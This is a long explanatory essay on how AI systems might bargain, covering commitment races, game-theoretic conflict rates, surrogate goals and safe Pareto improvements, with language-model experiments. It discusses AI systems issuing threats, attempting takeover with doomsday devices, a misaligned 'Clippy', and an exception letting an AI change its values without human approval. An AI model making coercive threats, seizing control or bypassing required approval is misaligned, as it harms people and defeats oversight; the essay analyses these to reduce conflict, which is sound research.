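How often two agents make incompatible demands depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, and each must commit to demanding either 60 or 40 without knowing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each.

| | Bob demands 60 | Bob demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
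| **Alice demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Let q be the chance Alice thinks there is that Bob demands 60. Demanding 60 is worth 60 × (1 − q) to her, and demanding 40 is worth 50 × (1 − q) + 40 × q, or 50 − 10q. The two are equal when q is 20 per cent. If q is lower, she does better to demand 60.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each side demands 60 with a probability of 20 per cent. The two sides fight in 4 per cent of encounters and earn 48 each on average. The execution rate is higher, at 20 per cent of threats to fight, because a side that demands 60 meets another demand of 60 one time in five.

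If each side wrongly believes that the other demands 60 only 10 per cent of the time, demanding 60 seems to be worth 54 and demanding 40 seems to be worth 49. Given that belief, each side sensibly demands 60, and conflict is certain. The belief is only ten percentage points below the equilibrium rate, but because both sides act on it, the true rate is 100 per cent.

Making conflict worse deters both sides, but it doesn't remove this problem. If conflict leaves each side with −100 instead of 0, each demands 60 only one time in fifteen in equilibrium, and conflict occurs in 0.44 per cent of encounters. But if each side thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will demand 60, demanding 60 seems to be worth 52 and demanding 40 only 49.5. Both then demand 60, so conflict is again certain, and it is much worse for both than when it left them with 0.

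| Payoff to each side from a clash | Chance that each demands 60 in equilibrium | Encounters that end in a clash | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| −100 | 6.7% | 0.44% | 49.3 |
| −10,000 | 0.1% | About one in a million | 49.99 |

The table partly supports the optimists, because in equilibrium the worst conflicts are so rare that they do the least damage on average. But this depends on agents having accurate beliefs about each other. In the last row, an average agent loses only about 0.01 compared with an even split. If one pair in a thousand underestimated each other and clashed, the average loss would rise to about 10.

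Overestimating how firm the other side will be does no harm. If both sides think there is a 30 per cent chance of meeting a demand of 60, both demand 40 and get 50 each, which is better than the equilibrium. Underestimating the other side's firmness is dangerous, but only if both sides do it. If one system in five makes this mistake and the rest demand 40, two independent systems clash 4 per cent of the time. Two systems with the same training might make the mistake together, which could raise the figure to as much as 20 per cent.

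### A model of bargaining with commitments

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a more general account of how two systems could commit to incompatible demands. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. In the button example, those two conditions were enough to stop Alice from ever carrying out a threat. The model therefore isolates a different cause of conflict, which the 2022 taxonomy also lists separately.

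The model divides the interaction at a time T, when both agents first know which bargaining program the other has committed to. A program specifies what an agent demands and what it does if bargaining fails, and it can take the other agent's program into account. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually agree, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if he refuses. Alice's program would fight one that always demands 60 per cent, while two programs that both settled for half would divide the resource peacefully.

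After T, the programs either agree on a division or make incompatible demands, in which case each agent does what its program prescribes. The important decisions come before T, when an agent can prepare, for instance by thinking about strategy or developing better ways to prove its commitments. It can also commit to only part of its program. For example, a developer might publish strong rules of impartiality for its system's bargaining, or an agent might hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. A partial commitment lets an agent influence others early without settling every detail while it still knows little.

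Agents can also open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet prove that she will follow it. Bob might use the delay to commit to a large demand, but this is worth doing only if he expects her to find out and adapt. By closing her channel until her program is ready, Alice can show him that he would gain nothing. But Bob may close his channel for the same reason, and then each acts without seeing what the other has done. This also happened in the example with the hour's delay, but there the two systems had no way to see each other's latest commitments, whereas here they have chosen not to look.

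This is why DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, which would mean assuming that their expectations about each other are correct. His follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, argues that bargainers may have a reason to avoid information that would correct their expectations. He recommends asking what each agent would plausibly believe about the other and which choice would then look best to it. In the 60/40 game, the conflict rate is 4 per cent in equilibrium, but if each side puts the chance of meeting a demand of 60 at 10 per cent instead of 20, both demand 60 and the rate is 100 per cent.

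The model leaves out reputation, the choices of human developers, and interactions among more than two agents. Each of these could make clashes more or less likely. DiGiovanni thinks agents can fail to coordinate their demands, but he rejects the idea that failure is inevitable or that rational agents must run the risk.

### Waiting, or giving way after a clash

Bob's simplest defence is to read Alice's program before choosing his own, perhaps on a server they both trust, so that he could always choose a compatible demand. But Alice can write her program to demand more if he looked first. She has a reason to, because a bargainer who looks before choosing is probably willing to adapt. If her program can't include such a clause, she can watch the server and commit to a large demand once he has read her program.

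Whether Bob should look depends on how likely Alice is to punish him for it by demanding more. Suppose he gets nothing if their demands clash, and there is a 10 per cent chance that she demands 60 if he doesn't look. If he commits to 60 without looking, he gets 54 on average. If looking didn't affect her demand, he would average 58 by looking, because he could take 60 when she demanded 40 and 40 when she demanded 60. Looking is therefore better unless it raises the chance that she demands 60 above 30 per cent. An agent that could look secretly would almost always want to. The danger of a clash is greatest when everyone can see who has looked.

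Bob might instead commit to demand 60 but accept 40 if Alice's demand is incompatible. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would always work, because an agent known to give way invites large demands. Suppose both sides in the 60/40 game demand 60, and each chooses in advance whether to be firm or flexible. Two flexible agents both give way and get 50 each. A firm agent gets 60 from a flexible one, who gets 40. Two firm agents fight. These are the same payoffs as in the original game, so the agents again gamble on being firm if they think the chance of meeting a firm opponent is below 20 per cent.

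Conditional commitments still prevent some conflicts. Two agents no longer fight if both would have backed down had they learned of each other's commitments in time. But conditional commitments don't help when both agents have decided that standing firm is worth the risk.

Alice and Bob might also avoid a clash if they reason alike, because each could then treat its own choice to make a fair demand as evidence that the other will make one too. That would require much more than a shared decision theory, for the reasons given in the discussion of the ultimatum game. *Taboo “equilibrium”* adds that even two agents that reason identically might have different evidence when they commit.

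### Fallback offers

Another approach is to accept that demands will sometimes clash and to prepare compromises that are better than conflict. DiGiovanni discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky in which each side prepares a series of fallback offers. The first is the division it considers fair, say one worth 100 to each side. If the other side refuses, it offers an outcome worth 98 to itself and 99 to the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. Because both sides do this, they will usually reach an agreement and avoid conflict. Neither gains by refusing a fair offer, because each later offer is worse for it too.

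DiGiovanni objects that an AI system might refuse to take part in the procedure. He imagines a misaligned system, Clippy, bargaining with an aligned one, Friendly. Clippy opts out because it is very confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure. It also expects that if both adopt the procedure, Friendly will have less to fear from a clash and will demand more.

The 60/40 game shows that Clippy's second worry is reasonable. If a fallback raises the payoff in a clash from 0 to 20, and both sides adjust their demands to the new equilibrium, clashes rise from 4 to 11 per cent of encounters and both sides earn less on average. Friendly could promise not to demand more because of the fallback, but Clippy could verify that promise only by knowing what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused to take part. That may be harder to prove than an ordinary commitment.

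In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half of the say in those values. The other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. Their programs could keep these demands but include a promise that, if bargaining fails, each system will attempt a takeover without using any doomsday device. This is a safe Pareto improvement. The two systems would still come into conflict, but the conflict would be much less destructive.

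Macé and colleagues summarise a stronger mathematical result. If all the agents use suitable programs of this kind, each gets at least as much as in its least preferred peaceful deal. In the 60/40 game that would be 40, so a clash would leave each side only 10 worse off than an even split. If the agents offered this guarantee unconditionally, however, each would do better to demand 60 whatever it believed about the other, and they would clash every time. The guarantee therefore has to apply only if neither side demands more because of it. DiGiovanni and his colleagues are still working out how far that condition can hold when one agent commits before the other.

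### Commitments that destroy only part of the value

An agent can also limit the damage on its own by committing to a punishment that grows with the size of the overlap between the demands. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* gives the example of two sides dividing a pie, each committed to taking 51 per cent. If the other side takes more than 49 per cent, each destroys the excess, plus a further half a per cent from the other's share for every 1 per cent by which its own share falls short of 51. When both sides make this commitment, each ends up with 47 per cent. Together they lose 6 per cent of the pie, whereas two all-or-nothing commitments might have destroyed all of it.

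The second part of the punishment is meant to deter greed. Without it, a side would lose nothing by demanding 70 per cent in the hope that the other side would ask for only 30, because it would still keep 49 per cent if it was wrong.

Applying the same rule to other demands shows how much protection it offers. If both sides demand a share D, each ends up with a share x, where

x = (100 − D) − ½ × (D − x), which gives x = 200 − 3D.

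Under this rule, if both sides demand 55 per cent, each gets 35 per cent; if both demand 60, each gets 20; and if both demand two-thirds, neither gets anything. The rule works well if the agents have nearly the same idea of a reasonable share, and poorly if they have badly misjudged each other. The essay's author expects superintelligent bargainers to nearly agree on what is reasonable, but that is the assumption in dispute.

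The flaw the author later found concerns agents that stick to a demand whatever others do, like a rock with the demand painted on it. A bargainer seems to gain by yielding to such an agent if it committed to its demand without anticipating that the bargainer would yield. Agents that do anticipate this get no encouragement to commit, because the exception doesn't cover them. But if many bargainers make this exception, agents that commit without thinking it through benefit, and the race to commit may start again.

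Even so, I see little reason for an agent to prefer total destruction to a graded punishment if both deter equally well.

### Agents that decide as if they had not looked

Some researchers think agents could avoid hasty commitments by being updateless, which means following the policy that looked best before they received certain information. The standard example is a stranger who tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the stranger pays you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin lands heads, paying gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

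Such an agent seems to have no need to commit early, because whenever a negotiation begins, it can do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one an agent makes only because it hasn't thought of another impartial way to divide things. But it doesn't help when two agents each refuse to let the other's demand influence their own. They are still playing the game of chicken, choosing at the same moment, and they may have started with different beliefs about each other.

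Being updateless could even make a mistaken belief harder to correct. Suppose Alice starts out thinking that only 10 per cent of opponents demand 60, but that more would if she were willing to adapt. She may then adopt a policy of demanding 60 whatever she learns. If she later discovers that Bob has also committed to 60, she still demands it because the policy looked best given her initial beliefs, whereas an ordinary agent would back down if it still could.

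Defenders reply that an updateless agent can still act on new information whenever its earlier self would have approved. That is true, but which information it should respond to depends on its starting beliefs about how others would exploit it, and nobody has found a rule that works for all starting beliefs. Agents that stake everything on those beliefs may lose badly and become less common, but agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to firmer ones. It isn't clear which kind would do better over time.

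### Learned defences against exploitation

Kokotajlo now puts more hope in defences that agents learn than in any simple decision theory. An AI system could be trained to have something like a sense of when another agent is exploiting it, and refuse whatever triggers that sense. It could put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might have committed to until it had found good principles for bargaining, while still learning about the rest of the world. It could also learn from history, since many societies have had to deal with people who swore binding oaths, and some of their ideas of fairness have worked between strangers.

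These defences, like a policy of refusing threats, deter only aggressors that adapt to them. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent that never gives in can still be hurt by one that committed earlier to harming anyone who resists, but he expects few agents to make such commitments.

A defence that relies on sensing exploitation can also raise false alarms. The two AGIs with different standards of fairness had this kind of defence, and it caused their war. A defence that only refuses bad deals is much safer than one that also punishes whoever proposed them, because a false alarm then only prevents a trade. An agent that puts off thinking about its rivals also won't notice when one has already committed.

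### Whether early systems would judge each other correctly

Intelligent agents might learn how others bargain if they see enough encounters. In some mathematical results, rational players who keep observing each other end up in equilibrium. In the 60/40 game, a rough calculation suggests that an agent would need to see about 50 comparable opponents to tell a 10 per cent chance of a firm demand from a 20 per cent chance, and about 800 to tell 5 per cent from 6.7 per cent. The first AI systems to bargain over very large stakes may have seen few such encounters, or none.

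Ignorance alone wouldn't make them reckless, though, because an agent that knows little about how common firm demands are should be very unwilling to risk a catastrophe. Suppose an agent starts out considering every rate of firm demands equally likely. If it then meets n opponents and none of them demands 60, it should put the chance that the next one will at 1/(n + 2). If the agent gets nothing from a clash, it would have to meet four such opponents before it was worth demanding 60 itself. That number rises to 14 if it loses 100 in a clash, and to 1,004 if it loses 10,000.

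The greater danger is that an agent has plenty of the wrong kind of experience. An AI system that negotiates thousands of ordinary contracts could easily meet 1,004 opponents who give way. But courts and competitors limit what those opponents can do, and most of the opponents have little at stake. DiGiovanni doubts that Alice could reliably predict Bob's behaviour in a lawless, high-stakes negotiation from what he did in safer ones. Bob would also have changed his own expectations in the meantime, partly by trying to predict agents like her. The data would fit many forecasts, and careful reasoning might not settle which was right.

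Agents also can't safely assume that others think as they do. DiGiovanni suggests that rational agents may fall into several groups, each able to predict accurately only its own members. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, compared 216 people with several leading language models and some purpose-built statistical agents in identical bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most, though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models did about equally well overall but used different strategies. An agent that predicted others' choices from what it would do itself would therefore have made mistakes even in this fairly simple game.

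Competition might not eliminate overconfident agents quickly. In the equilibrium of the 60/40 game, an agent that always demands 60 earns 48 on average, the same as one that always demands 40. The agent that always demands 60 does worse only when more than a fifth of its opponents also demand 60. A few overconfident agents could therefore last for a long time among well-calibrated ones, and two of them would fight whenever they met.

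The first advanced AI systems would have more accurate beliefs about each other if they came from a few developers who published their bargaining rules, if others could verify commitments within seconds, and if the systems had often bargained under similar conditions before. Secret military projects racing to develop AI would probably have none of these advantages. In April 2026, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that the models they had used were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of guidance.

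A developer could forbid its system from making any irreversible commitment without careful review. That would prevent some clashes, but rivals who knew about the rule could commit first and leave the system to adapt. In the 60/40 game, the system would lose at most 10 units by holding back, compared with an even split, and at least 50 in a clash. Where rivals might demand nearly everything, the possible loss from holding back would be far larger, and a developer under pressure might not accept it.

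## Threats redirected to harmless targets

Even if AI systems sometimes make incompatible commitments, they may be able to control what gets damaged as a result. Premise 5 of the optimistic argument is that they have arranged for the damage to fall on something harmless. If they usually make such arrangements, they could carry out a large share of their threats and still cause very little suffering.

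The oldest proposal of this kind is to give an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that it defends like its real one, so that threateners target the surrogate instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in a blog post a year later. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

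### How a surrogate goal works

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he does. Bob has handed the decision to an AI agent. Before any threat arrives, he gives the agent the extra goal of stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money. He makes the agent care about this exactly as much as about preventing the advertisements.

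Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead. The agent is just as likely to give in, and carrying out the threat would still cost her $100, so she loses nothing by switching. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have if it had given in to the original threat. If the agent refuses and Alice follows through, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

If the agent treats the two threats exactly equally, Alice has no reason to prefer either. Bob can make her prefer burning money by having the agent respond to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. He could also make the agent less willing to give in to threats against his business, but then a threatener who hadn't noticed the surrogate goal would be refused more often and might do more real damage. DiGiovanni points out that the agent only needs a policy of giving in equally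 often to the two kinds of threat, not a broad change in its values.

The earlier example of the button and the unknown loss shows how much this could save. When pressing the button cost Alice $500, her best demand was $4,750. Suppose Bob's agent treats a threat to burn $500 the same as a threat to press the button, and Alice switches to threatening to burn the money.

| | Execution rate | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain | Average amount destroyed |
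|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens to press the button | 47.5% | $3,622 | $2,256 | $1,366 |
| Alice threatens to burn her own money | 47.5% | $2,494 | $2,256 | $238 |

Alice carries out almost half of her threats in both rows. In the second row, she destroys only her own money. Bob still pays her as often and as much as before, so a surrogate goal protects him from executed threats but not from extortion.

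That is also why Alice has little reason to object. If Bob had a policy of never giving in, she would lose money and might try to defeat the policy with a commitment of her own. Another advantage, according to Oesterheld and colleagues, is that Bob needn't work out who has the stronger bargaining position. If he instead offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how much she could otherwise extract.

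### Why Alice has to believe it

Bob himself doesn't mind if Alice burns her money. If she suspects that his agent secretly doesn't mind either, she will expect it to ignore the surrogate threat, and she will threaten his business instead.

Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* why this belief may be hard to create. People mostly learn what others value by watching what they do. An agent that often spends money on protecting a business clearly cares about it. But an agent with a surrogate goal would ideally spend nothing on it outside negotiations, so observers would see no sign that the goal was real. The agent could spend a little to show that it was, but that would be a waste. Baumann suggests avoiding the problem by building AI systems whose goals everyone can inspect.

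Full transparency may not always be necessary. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by looking at what happened, such as a promise not to take a certain action. Presumably such promises work only if those who break them face consequences once the others find out.

Bob may also misjudge what each threat would cost Alice. If he thinks that hurting his business would cost her $100, but she has a friend at the local newspaper and could do it for $60, she will prefer to threaten his business. Baumann proposes making the surrogate goal a more attractive target, but this makes Bob easier to extort.

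The cost of this remedy varies a lot. In the button example, suppose Bob's agent treats a threat to burn $300 like a threat to press the $500 button. Alice's best demand rises from $4,750 to $4,850, and Bob loses only about $4 more on average than with an exactly matched surrogate goal. But suppose pressing the button costs $5,000 and the agent treats a threat to burn $2,500 as equivalent. Alice's best demand then rises from $2,500 to $3,750, and Bob loses $2,344 on average, more than the $2,188 he would have lost with no surrogate goal.

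### Two countries and a desert

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the general idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Geologists have found oil in the desert between them. Each parliament appoints an expert delegate, who can either send an army to demand the desert or use the army only for defence and let the other country have the desert.

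| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Either country could also leave its army at home and send only its leader to make the demand. Neither delegate would normally choose this, because a country with no army ready is more likely to be invaded. The parliaments trust their delegates' judgement but have no idea what the delegates will do.

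The parliaments can still agree on a change that is sure to help. Both tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and choose only whether their leader demands the desert or yields. They also tell the delegates to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The delegates now face the same numbers as in the table, so they should make the same choices. If both demand the desert, the leaders argue without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before.

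In symbols, let Π(G) be the outcome that the delegates reach when their instructions are to play game G, and let uᵢ be its value to country i. A changed game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty, for every country i.

The improvement is "safe" because nobody has to estimate how likely war was. It does assume that the delegates never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

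If the delegates play the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, war breaks out in 6.25 per cent of cases, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. After the change, the delegates clash just as often, but each country's average payoff rises to 1.

The parliaments must instruct their delegates to treat the clash as war. If the delegates used the true value of an argument between leaders, demanding would always be better than yielding, so both would always demand and each country would get 1. A country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert and got 2 would be worse off. Each parliament must also make its instructions depend on the other's, because otherwise one country could march into the other unopposed.

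### Fighting the war in a simulation

Simulated conflict applies the same idea to a fight. Two AI systems commit to bargain as they would have without the simulation. If they fail to agree, they simulate the war that would have followed and divide the prize according to the result. In Fearon's example of two states disputing $100, war cost each state $20 and was worth $30 to each on average. A free simulation would be worth $50 to each on average, and so would the lottery that Clifton proposed in place of war.

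DiGiovanni mentions two possible historical precedents, single combat between champions and counting coup, though he warns of important differences. Counting coup was a custom of Native American peoples of the Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away.

As with the lottery for a holy site, something has to bind the loser to the result. Both sides also have to trust the simulation, which may require them to reveal military secrets. And they must keep bargaining as if failing to agree would still cost them $20 each. A state that expects only $30 from war would accept an offer of $31, but if it expects $50 from a simulation, it has a reason to reject any offer below $50, and the two sides may agree much less often.

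### Why each agent might choose to take part

Even if an arrangement is better for everyone than what they would otherwise have done, one party may hope for something better still. Aliceland might prefer to order its delegate to demand the desert at all costs, hoping that Bobbesia would back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that Oesterheld himself has described this as a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements.

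*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) partly fills the gap for agents that can read each other's programs. In its example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their employers. The first assistant's employer gets 3 from meeting in slot 1, and the second's gets 3 from slot 2. Each employer gets 1 from any other slot and nothing if there is no meeting. Each assistant thinks the other will probably give way, so both insist on their favourite slot and the meeting never happens.

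Suppose each assistant adds a renegotiation step to its program. The programs first work out what their original plans would lead to. If the plans clash, each proposes a replacement at least as good for both sides, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Here both could propose slot 3, which gives each employer 1. An assistant risks little by adding this step, because it matters only when insisting has already failed.

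The proposals might not match, so each program can name a whole set of replacements that it would accept. This set can include outcomes that give the other side no more than it would have got by conceding completely, so offering them doesn't reward the other side for holding out. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each agent does at least as well by its own estimate if it includes such outcomes. The guarantee in the 60/40 game follows from this, because if all the agents include them, none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded.

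The proof depends on three main assumptions:

- **Simultaneous commitment.** The agents commit independently, and none treats its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument seems to survive without this assumption.
- **Beliefs.** No agent expects others to bargain harder because it is willing to accept a fallback. This is reasonable if bargaining harder would disqualify them from the fallback. But an opponent might react to the bare fact that an agent uses such methods, without looking at the conditions attached.
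- **Verifiable counterfactual behaviour.** Each agent can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Otherwise it can't tell whether the other side raised its demands because a fallback was available.

The agents must also find each other's commitments fully credible and know what every outcome is worth to everyone. Macé and colleagues think conditional disclosure would make it easy to extend the result to cases where agents have private information.

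How much this guarantee helps Bob depends on what Alice demands. Suppose the only peaceful outcomes are that he pays her $1,000 or that she leaves him alone. With the guarantee, a failed negotiation would leave him with at least $9,000 and her with at least $10,000, instead of nothing and $9,500. If she had demanded all his money, the guarantee would not help him, because giving in would leave him with nothing. The guarantee helps most when the threatened harm is far worse than giving the threatener everything it wants, as may well be true of threats to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

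Agents can't count on anything better than this guarantee, even if they renegotiate many times. Each might believe the other will give up almost everything in the final round. Both would then offer only tiny improvements until time ran out.

### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether developers can give an AI agent a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and checked them by hand. In one, a fraudulent business directory demands a fee from a restaurant owner and threatens to spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the directory threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost the restaurant. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas.

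The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus whether the target should give in, usually 20 times for each scenario. A perfect method would make a model give in to each surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the matching real threat, and would change nothing else. They compared several methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
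- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer real ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then had it rewrite any such threat as the matching real one, and finally asked for a decision on the rewritten text. Each step was a separate conversation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

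Using separate conversations keeps the model from seeing, when it decides, that the original threat was harmless. If it knew, it might reason that its user had nothing to lose and refuse more often, which would defeat the scheme.

| Method | Match between surrogate and real threats | Average change in unrelated decisions about burning money |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | A little over 5 percentage points, or more than 10 if the model could not reason before answering |
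| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
| Three-step procedure | Close second | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

The last column shows results for 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. A good surrogate goal shouldn't make an agent campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to real threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt noticeably lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, mainly because the model refused to answer more often. The three-step procedure worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 scenarios produced usable answers.

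These results are encouraging about the target's side of the scheme. The models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably do the detection and rewriting more easily. But the researchers had to shape the behaviour they then tried to copy. Some models tended never to give in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers instructed them when to yield and when to refuse.

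The experiments also had no threatener who could choose between targets, so they didn't test whether real threateners would switch. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business owner might answer negative advertisements with a positive campaign. It isn't obvious what the equivalent response would be to a threat to burn money.

### Protected agents may bargain harder

People with insurance sometimes take more risks, and an agent with a surrogate goal might do the same. As in the 60/40 game, a softer fallback can lead to more clashes and leave both sides worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show how to avoid this by also improving the peaceful outcomes in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*.

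The next example is another game of chicken. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each gets −9. The second driver can also concede outright, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never concede for nothing, but if the drivers can pay each other, they can share the 8.

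The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and reveal them together, and commit in advance to what each result will mean. If only the first driver writes "dare", the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash. These rules move each payoff halfway towards 5, which shrinks the gaps between the payoffs in proportion, so the drivers have no reason to dare more often. The table compares the equilibria in which both drivers behave alike.

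| | Chance that each dares | Chance that both dare | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 17% | 2.8% | 2.67 |
| Only the crash improves, from −9 to −2 | 40% | 16% | 2.20 |
| Every payoff moves halfway to 5 | 17% | 2.8% | 3.83 |

Softening the crash alone makes the drivers so much bolder that both lose on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest selling the savings to an outsider. The players always take the outcome with the highest total value, but they promise to pay the outsider whatever they would have lost by following their written choices. They share the price the outsider pays for this promise. They then lose as much from a clash on paper as from a real one, so they stay just as careful. Both methods assume the players can pay each other or an outsider freely, which may be impossible when they value very different things.

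Even with the right payoffs, an agent might raise its demands before joining the scheme. DiGiovanni describes two tests for this. Participation independence means that an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. Foreknowledge independence means that it demands the same amount as it would have if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that the opponent would stay out. It passes the first test but fails the second. If the opponent does stay out, the higher demand could cause a real conflict that the scheme can't make less harmful.

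Timing could therefore be crucial. If an AI system adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands, it cares about the threats those demands might provoke. If its developer sets the demands first, knowing that threats will target something harmless, the developer has little reason to be careful. Oesterheld worries that people could make this mistake decades in advance, for example by training AI systems differently because they expect surrogate goals to protect them.

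### Disagreements and threats that stay on target

Bargainers may also disagree about which improvement to use. Macé and colleagues give the example of two parties who would both rather hold a lottery than fight over a territory. One wants the odds to match its chance of winning the war, while the other insists on even odds. If neither gives way, they fight. The guarantee that DiGiovanni and colleagues proved limits this problem, because agents can accept each other's fallback offers without agreeing on a single fair one. However, their example of endless tiny improvements shows that the guarantee doesn't remove the problem.

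Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. Allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements available much more often, but also tended to make choosing between them harder, because each side could ask for a larger share of the gains. Changing the delegates' goals, as in the desert example, tended to leave the two sides less to argue about.

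Some threateners would still target Bob's real goal. A careless one might not notice the surrogate, and a spiteful one would rather hurt Bob than burn money. Alice might also have built her automatic machine before Bob adopted his surrogate goal, in which case the machine would still destroy his $10,000. Surrogate goals therefore work best against threateners who are well informed, care only about what they can gain, and have not yet committed. The first two qualities also make a threatener less likely to misjudge its target.

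### How AI developers could rule the option out

DiGiovanni and his colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk expect advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though they don't consider this overwhelmingly likely. His April 2026 research agenda describes several mistakes that could prevent this.

A sensible safety rule could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose a developer forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval, to keep the system under control. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by allowing one exception, for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. An early system might also make a crude, permanent commitment to punish anyone who refuses its demands, which would prevent its successors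 from replacing the punishment with something harmless.

Other mistakes would leave the option open but give rivals a reason to reject it. For example, a system might visibly raise its demands because it expected protection. DiGiovanni adds that general progress in AI may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. Even if nobody makes a lasting mistake, systems might adopt these methods only after the first serious conflict.

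The organisation is developing tests for such mistakes, for example by checking whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, describes the kinds of behaviour he would count as clearly bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports initial work on these tests but says that very limited capacity is slowing progress. DiGiovanni also thinks that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he is uncertain how much researchers can learn about future models from today's.

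### How much real harm would remain

Redirecting threats could greatly reduce harm even if it made agents bolder. If nine in ten executed threats fell on harmless targets, the total number of executed threats would have to rise tenfold to cause as much real harm as before, assuming the threats that still hit real targets were no worse than average. This strongly supports the optimists' view, because the reduction in harm doesn't depend on anyone bargaining well enough to avoid clashes altogether.

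It is less certain that the remaining harm would be negligible, because the pairs of systems that fail to redirect their threats may also be the ones most likely to carry them out. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of encounters between AI systems end in an executed threat, and that 95 per cent of pairs have arranged to redirect their threats. If executed threats were equally common among prepared and unprepared pairs, only 0.05 per cent of encounters would end in real harm. But a system that commits in a hurry is more likely to end up in an encounter where a threat is executed, and less likely to have prepared a harmless target. If every executed threat involved an unprepared pair, 1 per cent of encounters would still end in real harm.

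Premise 5 is therefore most convincing for mature systems that can inspect each other and have had time to prepare, but these systems were already the most likely to avoid executed threats. There is much less reason to assume that the first powerful systems, built in a race and perhaps bound by rules their developers wrote for other purposes, will have a harmless target in place when bargaining fails.

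## Language models in simulated crises and negotiations

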